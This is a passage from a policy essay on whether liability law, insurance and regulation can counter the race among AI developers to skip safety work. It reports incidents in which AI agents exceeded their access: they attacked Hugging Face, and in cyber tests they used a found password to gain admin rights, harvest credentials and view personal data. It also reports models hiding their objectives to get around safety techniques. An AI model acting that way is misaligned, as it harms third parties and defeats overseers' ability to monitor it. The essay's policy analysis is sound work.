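There have already been some warnings. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, so these incidents are stronger evidence of weak test environments than of AI turning against people.

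Small accidents can also make precautions profitable. A secure sandbox that stops an agent from breaking into one company might also stop a much more capable agent from causing a disaster. In the earlier example, the precaution cost $10 billion and saved the company $4 billion a year in expected losses from the catastrophe. The company would buy the precaution if it also saved at least $6 billion a year by preventing ordinary accidents.

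The cost of a small accident can be a poor measure of the risk a company took. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes a hypothetical failed trial of an AI system in which 100 people each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation would be $10 million. The company had also run a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, 200 times the compensation. Unless a court adds punitive damages, the company pays only for the accident that happened and learns to plan for losses of $10 million.

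People also have to notice the warning and pass it on. The crew that saved a 737 MAX the day before its fatal crash did not explain in their report how they had done it. AI developers could miss warnings too, as OpenAI allegedly did for days after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

More capable models might give fewer visible warnings. Nolan reports that Anthropic tells investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives or behavior. The company adds that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result." A developer that saw fewer incidents each year could then struggle to tell whether its models had become safer or better at concealing what they do.

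## Could liability law and insurance restore the incentive?

A developer that couldn't pay for a catastrophe may be able to pay for a smaller accident that is a warning sign of one. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who calls the largest harms practically non-compensable, wants courts to use these smaller accidents to charge developers for the risk of catastrophe. Other proposals would use money from rival developers or insurers. All of these proposals, including Weil's, would put more money at stake, but only up to a limit.

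### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages when a developer's practices nearly caused a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it did.

Suppose a careless practice has a chance q of causing a catastrophe, and that L dollars of the damage would be more than the developer could pay. The same practice has a chance r of causing a smaller accident whose victims win in court. To charge the developer for the whole unpayable risk, the punitive damages P must satisfy

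rP = qL, so P = qL/r

The ratio r/q is the number of payable accidents for each catastrophe. If the unpayable damage is $1 trillion, the punitive damages are:

| Payable accidents per catastrophe | Punitive damages in each accident |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion |
| 100 | $10 billion |
| 10 | $100 billion |
| 1 | $1 trillion |

Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could in principle pay any of these except the last. The proposal therefore works best if many smaller accidents come before a catastrophe. It would do little about an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause a disaster.

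Weil points to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a useful kind of warning. It exposed weakened safeguards and poor containment, which could also lead to far worse accidents. If OpenAI had expected to pay for the risk of those accidents, it would have had more reason to fix both problems in advance.

The main difficulty is that a court would have to estimate q for something that has never happened. If one expert's estimate is 100 times another's, the damages differ by the same factor. The U.S. Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the ordinary compensation would be acceptable. In the earlier example, a failed trial did $10 million of harm and ran a $2 billion risk. Nine times the compensation would be $90 million, less than 5 percent of the risk. Courts might still accept Weil's approach,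 because in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) the Supreme Court took into account the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused.

Few cases would reach a verdict. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable injury claims settle. The threat of punitive damages would make developers pay more to settle, but it could also give them more reason to keep near misses secret.

### Making rivals share the bill

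Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that all frontier AI developers pay for damage that one of them can't cover. The developer that caused the disaster would normally pay until it had nothing left. The others would then split the rest based on how risky each one is, using a formula that might include computing power, model size and AI revenue. The agency that insures American bank deposits also charges riskier banks more.

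Suppose there are five developers, each able to pay $200 billion, and one causes $600 billion of damage. It pays $200 billion, and the other four split the remaining $400 billion according to their shares of the risk. If those shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they pay $160 billion, $120 billion, $80 billion and $40 billion, and the victims receive full compensation. After a $5 trillion disaster, the whole industry could pay only $1 trillion, a fifth of the damage.

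The plan gives a developer's rivals a new incentive to reduce its risk of causing the disaster. It gives the developer itself no direct new reason to be careful, because a developer that caused the disaster would lose everything anyway. If the developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing the $600 billion disaster, the rival with the largest share has an expected loss of $1.6 billion a year. Halving the risk would save that rival an average of $800 million a year.

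Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits. They would also have more reason to share tools for controlling AI, because the inventor of such a tool would benefit when competitors used it.

Moral hazard is a worry because other companies would pay for part of a developer's mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible developer go bankrupt before anyone else pays. But bankruptcy could also interrupt valuable safety work, or let a less careful company acquire the developer's staff and technology. Friedman therefore considers letting the other companies pay earlier, perhaps as a loan the responsible developer must repay.

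Rival developers would probably find it harder to monitor each other, because they guard their research closely. Anthropic, for example, removed evidence from METR's report partly to avoid helping competitors. The suggested formula also depends more on a developer's size than on how careful it is. A large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one, and could reduce its share only by shrinking, unless the formula also counted safety practices.

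Companies could also use cooperation on safety to limit competition. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout criticizes AI companies for seeking immunity from laws against collusion, their own regulator, and freedom from state laws.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power companies have shared liability for about half a century. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from lawsuits and private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage. Today the money for victims comes in two layers:

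- The operator's insurance pays first. In 2024, a large nuclear plant had to carry $500 million of liability cover.
- If that runs out, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute. In 2024, each could owe up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge, in yearly installments.

The two layers together provided about $16 billion, and the law caps liability for an accident at that total. Congress has promised to consider compensation above the cap but has not committed to any amount.

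Suppose a nuclear accident does $10 billion of damage. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and reactor operators cover the other $9.5 billion by paying $100 million for each of the 95 reactors they run. The operator that had the accident pays no more per reactor than the others, so the pooled payments alone give it little reason to be careful. It still has a reason to prevent accidents because it would lose an expensive power plant, but an AI developer might still have its model after a disaster.

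Nuclear operators do monitor each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. The pooled payments may have contributed little to this. Operators had a separate reason to monitor each other, because another serious accident could have turned the public and regulators against the entire industry.

The second layer is also untested, because no American accident has ever required the pooled payments. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer. A worse accident could exceed both layers. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite a simulated attack on nuclear plants with losses of over $240 billion, 15 times the $16 billion available.

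The best argument against copying all of Price-Anderson for AI is that developers don't need a liability cap to persuade them to build, and a cap would weaken their existing incentive to prevent accidents. But Price-Anderson's insurance also covers anyone who may be liable for an accident, so victims don't need to work out which company's insurer should pay. That feature could help people harmed by AI. Trout similarly finds that insurance works best alongside rules that make one company liable or don't require victims to prove fault.

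### Insurance that developers must buy

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire private auditors, licensed by the government, to check their safety. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay these auditors, who would therefore have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke lenient auditors' licenses, but to identify them it would need the technical expertise it was relying on auditors to provide.

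Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated the danger, so it would have a reason to assess the developer accurately. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark is now on billions of products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed to know which electrical equipment was dangerous. American car insurers, who pay for pedestrian injuries, fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

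Compulsory insurance could change the behavior of even a developer rich enough to pay for a disaster. Suppose a $20 billion disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a precaution costing $60 million a year would halve that chance. The developer's overconfident founders put the chance at 0.1 percent, so they expect the precaution to save only $10 million a year and reject it. An insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge about $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it, plus its own costs. The founders would buy the precaution to save $100 million a year in premiums, even if they still thought the insurer was wrong.

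Weil and Trout disagree about which risks the insurance should cover. Weil concentrates on harms likely enough for insurers to price and pay for. Trout would require insurance only for catastrophes, because customers already give developers some reason to prevent ordinary product accidents. Weil expects competition to keep prices accurate, while Trout prefers a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. Trout would also ban "pure captives," insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a developer with such an insurer would mostly be paying itself.

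Competition among insurers works well when claims are frequent enough to expose bad prices. If a disaster happens once in 50 years, the insurer that charges too little can win the most customers and look the most successful for decades. This supports Trout's idea of a single insurer for catastrophes, though an insurer without competitors could become careless or charge too much. Mutual ownership would help with overcharging, because any surplus would belong to the developers.

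*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), develops the idea of a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool their safety research. The article argues that lawyers now settle most cases when experts should be finding out what went wrong. A mutual's incident reviews could give developers some of what airlines get from crash investigations. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the AI insurance business where Trout works, so all three have a commercial interest in the subject.

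A small mutual has a serious moral hazard problem. If five developers share losses equally, one that causes a $20 billion disaster pays only $4 billion. Its incentive to prevent the disaster is a fifth of what it would be without insurance, and the mutual has to restore the rest through safety standards and higher premiums for careless members. But the members would be setting rules for themselves, and might agree on lenient ones or on rules that keep new competitors out.

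Neither plan would cover the largest disasters. Weil accepts that insurers could not pay the damages from these either, so premiums would hardly reflect the risk. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, while keeping some public supervision. Insurance could still reduce the largest risks indirectly, since precautions such as a secure sandbox help prevent both moderate and extreme accidents.

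Developers could raise more money by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors might put $1 billion into a fund and receive interest for as long as no specified disaster occurred. If one did, their money would go toward paying for the damage. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) argues that these bonds could also push developers to adopt tougher safety standards. Investors would presumably demand higher interest from a developer they thought dangerous. But $10 billion of bonds would cover only 0.2 percent of a $5 trillion disaster.

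GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists government support as another possible way to cover extreme AI risks. The U.S. government already shares the cost of large terrorist attacks with insurers, up to $100 billion a year. The danger is that taxpayers would be paid too little for taking on the risk, as they were for airlines after September 11.

### Putting a price on imaginary disasters

Insurers have almost no past losses from which to estimate the cost of an AI catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues suggest adapting a method the U.S. Treasury uses for terrorism. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers in the terrorism program to estimate how much they would lose.

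In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. Insurers receive the exact location of the crash and an assumption about how long the cloud service will be down. They estimate the total losses and how much they and the government would pay. At least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond each year. The whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

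An AI version could ask insurers to estimate the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack or a biological weapon. The main doubt is whether they could usefully estimate the damage from a disaster that might be global and trigger other disasters. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers already know how to value much of the damage, whatever caused it. They also point out that many people considered terrorism uninsurable in late 2001, but private insurers now cover it throughout the United States.

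The exercise estimates the cost of a disaster but not its probability, and an insurer needs both to set a premium. A $240 billion disaster with a one in 1,000 chance each year has an expected cost of $240 million a year. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected cost is $2.4 million a year. Better estimates of damage would help governments prepare, but they wouldn't make a developer pay for the risk it creates.

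### What insurers are doing now

Some large insurers have noticed losses from AI and started to exclude it from their policies, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). AIG and W. R. Berkley are among those that have moved to exclude AI-related liability from standard business policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes four government measures to build a stronger AI insurance market. Allen wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI.

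These exclusions could make AI either safer or more dangerous. A hospital that has to pay for an AI model's mistakes out of its own funds may demand a safer model, or insist that the developer promise to cover its losses. But a small deployer that loses its insurance may be unable to pay the damages a court awards, and so may be less careful.

Meanwhile, specialist AI insurance is growing. Weil notes that Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London now cover losses from chatbot errors. Some cyber insurance also covers deepfake fraud. These policies mostly cover ordinary business losses, which are much smaller than the catastrophes that worry Trout.

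Insurance against cyberattacks is the closest precedent, and it isn't encouraging. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff drew on it in a skeptical 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, they found that lawyers often try to keep investigations of data breaches confidential, which makes it harder for insurers and other companies to learn from them. Lawyers for an AI developer would have the same reason for secrecy after an accident.

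Skeptics have documented similar failures in other kinds of insurance. Trout cites their examples of insurers that charged too little to win customers, failed to work together, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability. A single catastrophe insurer might avoid the first two problems because it would have no competitors, but it would still need the power to make developers reveal what went wrong.

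### Liability law in December 2026

The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law would work better. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes Sacks telling AI companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

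Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak to restore the incentive for safety. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the business using its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably apply strict liability to frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a city. But courts are reluctant to expand that category, and judges sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would be enormous. Van der Merwe and colleagues see liability as a useful supplement to regulation, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

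Others fear that liability will be too strong. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that software has driven American growth for two decades while largely escaping liability, and that lawsuits could bring this to a "dramatic halt." It points out that the government has protected other valuable technologies from liability, including COVID-19 vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches.

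#### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to strengthen liability. Around the end of September, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse it, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In October, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for victims to sue developers, and on the same day the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

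The Congress that takes office in January is more willing to regulate AI, but the president can veto its bills. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects this to favor lighter rules. Overriding a veto would require two thirds of the votes in both houses.

Anthropic has mostly asked for rules that apply before an accident. In October, it presented its own draft bill, which would require testing, public reports and access for independent evaluators (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). The bill would also let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Later that month, Anthropic told California's governor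 that officials should be able to ask courts to block risky models (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI*).

In late November, Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. The omission of liability fits the company's warnings to investors about disasters too large to insure, because a rule that prevents a disaster works whether or not anyone could pay for the damage.

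Anthropic's position on state laws matters for liability too, since most American injury law comes from the states. In June, the company said Congress should override state AI laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that by late November, Amodei wanted any federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas.

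#### States and Europe

Several states have considered using private auditors, with different effects on liability. Weil describes a California bill, SB 813, that would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met an approved private organization's standards. The bill failed in 2026. Connecticut has created a pilot program in which certification helps a company defend itself in court but doesn't make it immune. Weil objects to full protection because it would give a developer a reason to do only what earned the certificate, even if it knew of a cheap precaution that would make its model safer.

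The European Union is making it easier to sue. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence.

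These rules could help the family of someone who died after using a chatbot, especially if the developer holds the important evidence. They would do less for a business like Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used only for work. Developers may also escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although EU countries can limit this defense.

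#### A lawsuit to stop development

In November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a California court under the state's unfair competition law. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which damages can't do. Their complaint lists hacking by developers' own AI agents, and Claims Journal reports that it also cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

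An injunction, a court order to stop, can take effect before anyone is hurt, and its force doesn't depend on how much money a developer has. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, so a general fear of catastrophe isn't enough. The judge would also have to decide how dangerous a model must be before a court can stop its development, which neither the Trump administration nor Congress has settled.

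## Does the race between AI developers outweigh the cost of an accident?

Lawsuits and insurance premiums raise the cost of an accident to a developer, but its decisions also depend on what it gains by getting ahead of competitors. In the example based on Savage's formula, a hypothetical airline could save $20 million a year by letting its crash risk double, while an AI developer that skips a few months of safety work may take the lead in a new market.

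Suppose that leading the market is worth $500 billion more to a developer than following. A precaution would delay its next model and lower its chance of leading by 4 percentage points, which costs it $20 billion on average. The precaution would also remove a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the developer $100 billion, which saves it only $1 billion on average. Ignoring the price of the precaution itself, the developer takes it only if

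Δp × D > Δw × V

Here Δp is the reduction in the chance of an accident, D is what an accident costs the developer, Δw is the lost chance of leading, and V is the value of the lead. In this example, D would have to exceed $2 trillion, which few companies could pay. So a large prize can make a developer careless even about accidents it could afford to pay for.

Nobody knows how large V is. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was talking about a $30 trillion market before it sold shares to the public. That figure is the revenue all sellers might earn, so V, one company's gain from being first, must be far smaller. Karpf also describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI, which had the early lead with ChatGPT, so leading has not secured the market so far.

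A lead could become more valuable if AI speeds up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that this process had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. A developer a few months ahead might then gain a lead that rivals could never close. Executives who believe this will race for that lead even if they are wrong.

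### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how far such a race could push developers to cut safety. Their model has n teams and four steps:

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI.
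4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The enmity, e, is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilled rival by cutting safety.

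In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, on average. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, its risk of disaster is higher by ε. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

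ε × se/μ = ε/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, teams take fewer precautions when more teams are competing or when they care more about who wins.

When every team knows all the capabilities, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, written Δ. The runner-up could win by setting its safety just below s − Δ, and its payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader therefore cuts its own safety until the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking it:

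s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e

With e = 1 and an advantage of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.3 and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. Doubling its advantage to 0.6 lowers that chance to 40 percent. A close race is more dangerous because the leader would lose its lead if it were more careful.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all |
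|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and more information about capabilities usually raise the risk here. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. But if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

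The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has only one race and one winner, and leaves out customers, courts and regulators. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it also assumes a disaster hurts every company equally. That paper adds a windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. This would reduce the advantage of winning over losing, which would lower e.

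Supporters of market incentives could most reasonably object that safety always slows a team down in this model, when customers may actually prefer a safer product. But the model does weaken their argument that the cost of an accident will keep developers careful. A team that causes a disaster loses everything, yet it may still take the risk because losing the race is nearly as bad.

### What later models changed

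Real developers compete over many models. In *To regulate or not* (2019), players choose in each of many rounds whether to pay for safety or skip it and move faster. A player's own risk of disaster rises the more often they skip it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a similar race between two teams that split market income according to their speed.

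Suppose that skipping safety makes a team 50 percent faster than a careful rival and raises its market share from 50 to 60 percent. If the team loses everything in a disaster, and we ignore safety costs and any prize for finishing first, skipping safety increases its expected market share as long as the chance of disaster is below one in six. So a penalty that falls on the careless team can stop the race when accidents are likely, but a 1 percent chance of disaster would hardly discourage anyone.

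Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons AI developers go too fast. Each bears only part of the danger its speed creates, which is an externality, and each is also competing for a prize. Gan models three developers choosing how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, as they move from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, it would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1 percent. The developers themselves would be better off if they all slowed down.

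Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At racing speed, another month of delay would lower H by 0.083. Each developer discounts later payoffs by 0.25 percent a month and counts only a third of the hazard. Without a prize, each would therefore accept a month's delay that lowered H by more than 3 × 0.0025 = 0.0075. They refuse a reduction 11 times that size, so the prize must explain most of their haste.

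This result depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk at full speed come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the developers would race at that speed. By one measure, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk of catastrophe from racing, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. The model shows how a prize could outweigh a shared danger, but it isn't evidence that this has happened.

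*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. Falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. The experiment was highly simplified, and its participants were not running real companies.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that matches people at most tasks) is in a racer's own interest. It argues that racing creates serious risks for the racer too, that the prize may be smaller than people think, and that racing provokes opponents to speed up. Many people instead see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If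 the paper is right, better information about the prize might slow the race without any penalty.

### Why Trout blames the race

Trout had earlier treated limited assets as the main problem and was surprised to change his mind. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident.

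Customers reward a developer for preventing common failures, but Trout points out that preventing a catastrophe may bring in no customers. The work might still be profitable in the long run, but many start-ups lose money and have to keep growing to satisfy their investors. Their managers are likely to worry more about falling behind, which could soon put the company out of business, than about a disaster that will probably not happen while they are in charge.

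As evidence, Trout cites news reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. OpenAI also disbanded the team it created to keep future superhuman AI under control. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because the survey shows what researchers prefer and a company can have other reasons for reorganizing a team.

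Developers also have less reason to fund safety research because rivals can benefit from it without paying. Suppose a new method for controlling AI costs $1 billion to develop and would save each of five developers $300 million in expected losses. The method is worth $1.5 billion to the industry, but a developer that pays for it alone and publishes it loses $700 million. Economists call the benefit to the other four a spillover. The research costs the same regardless of how much a developer sells, so a company with a small market share has even less reason to pay for it. Trout expects underinvestment to be worst in basic research, such as new ways to build AI that is safe by design. LeCun's hopes for safe AI depend on this kind of research.

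In his November 2026 essay, Amodei treats spillovers as an advantage. Anthropic publishes its safety methods partly so that other companies will adopt them, as part of what he calls a "Race to the Top." To put pressure on competitors, he asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

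If Amodei is right, a developer can recover some of the cost of safety research by attracting better staff. But he is describing his own company's strategy, and he gives no figures. He also admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

AI developers' written commitments give some evidence of how competition affects the companies. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents explain how a company will manage the risks of more capable models, and most such measures are voluntary.

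Some frameworks have included an exception for competition. The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. It let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger.

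That reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for all of them. If one developer drops a safeguard, a second can argue that doing the same adds little risk, and a third can then cite both to justify dropping it too. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar ratchet, in which each team cuts safety slightly in response to the others. OpenAI's conditions could slow this process, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met them.

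Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. The change is strong evidence that competition can weaken a safety promise, because Anthropic's founders started the company to make AI development safer. It doesn't show that Anthropic's models became more dangerous, because a promise to pause changes what a company does only if it would otherwise have continued.

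Shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. According to The Next Web, the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February change. The signers ranged from safety researchers to supporters of faster AI development. The number of signatures shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but the February change is better evidence of how the company behaves under pressure.

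Anthropic has also indicated that it would behave differently in a slower race. In September it published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company expects these figures would change if developers coordinated their pace.

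### Attempts to slow down

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident caused the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a lot when leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart." A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

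The company had also already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. These transfers are harder to dismiss than a promise because they take skilled people away from the race.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, which is evidence against the idea that shareholders always punish a developer for slowing down. But the figure covers a single morning and, unlike an event study, doesn't subtract the movement of the wider market. Investors may have been reacting to rumors, circulating that weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

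It is also unclear how much the delay slowed Anthropic. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished the first stage of training some new models and would have used the time to refine them anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. A third defended Anthropic for refusing to stop completely on its own. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and only a 60 percent chance when a rival does, leaving the race makes everyone less safe. But if every developer thinks it is the careful one, they can all use this argument to keep racing.

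In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties or limits on development speed, so Gan expects it to leave the reward for racing unchanged.

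#### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

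Such an agreement needs a measure of capability that every developer can use. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It comes from the model's loss, its average prediction error during the main training:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 2.08 has a perplexity of 8, meaning it is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

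Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate. But he pointed out that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later training in which it practices tasks such as writing code. Developers could also manipulate the measure. A limit on loss alone might move the race to reinforcement learning.

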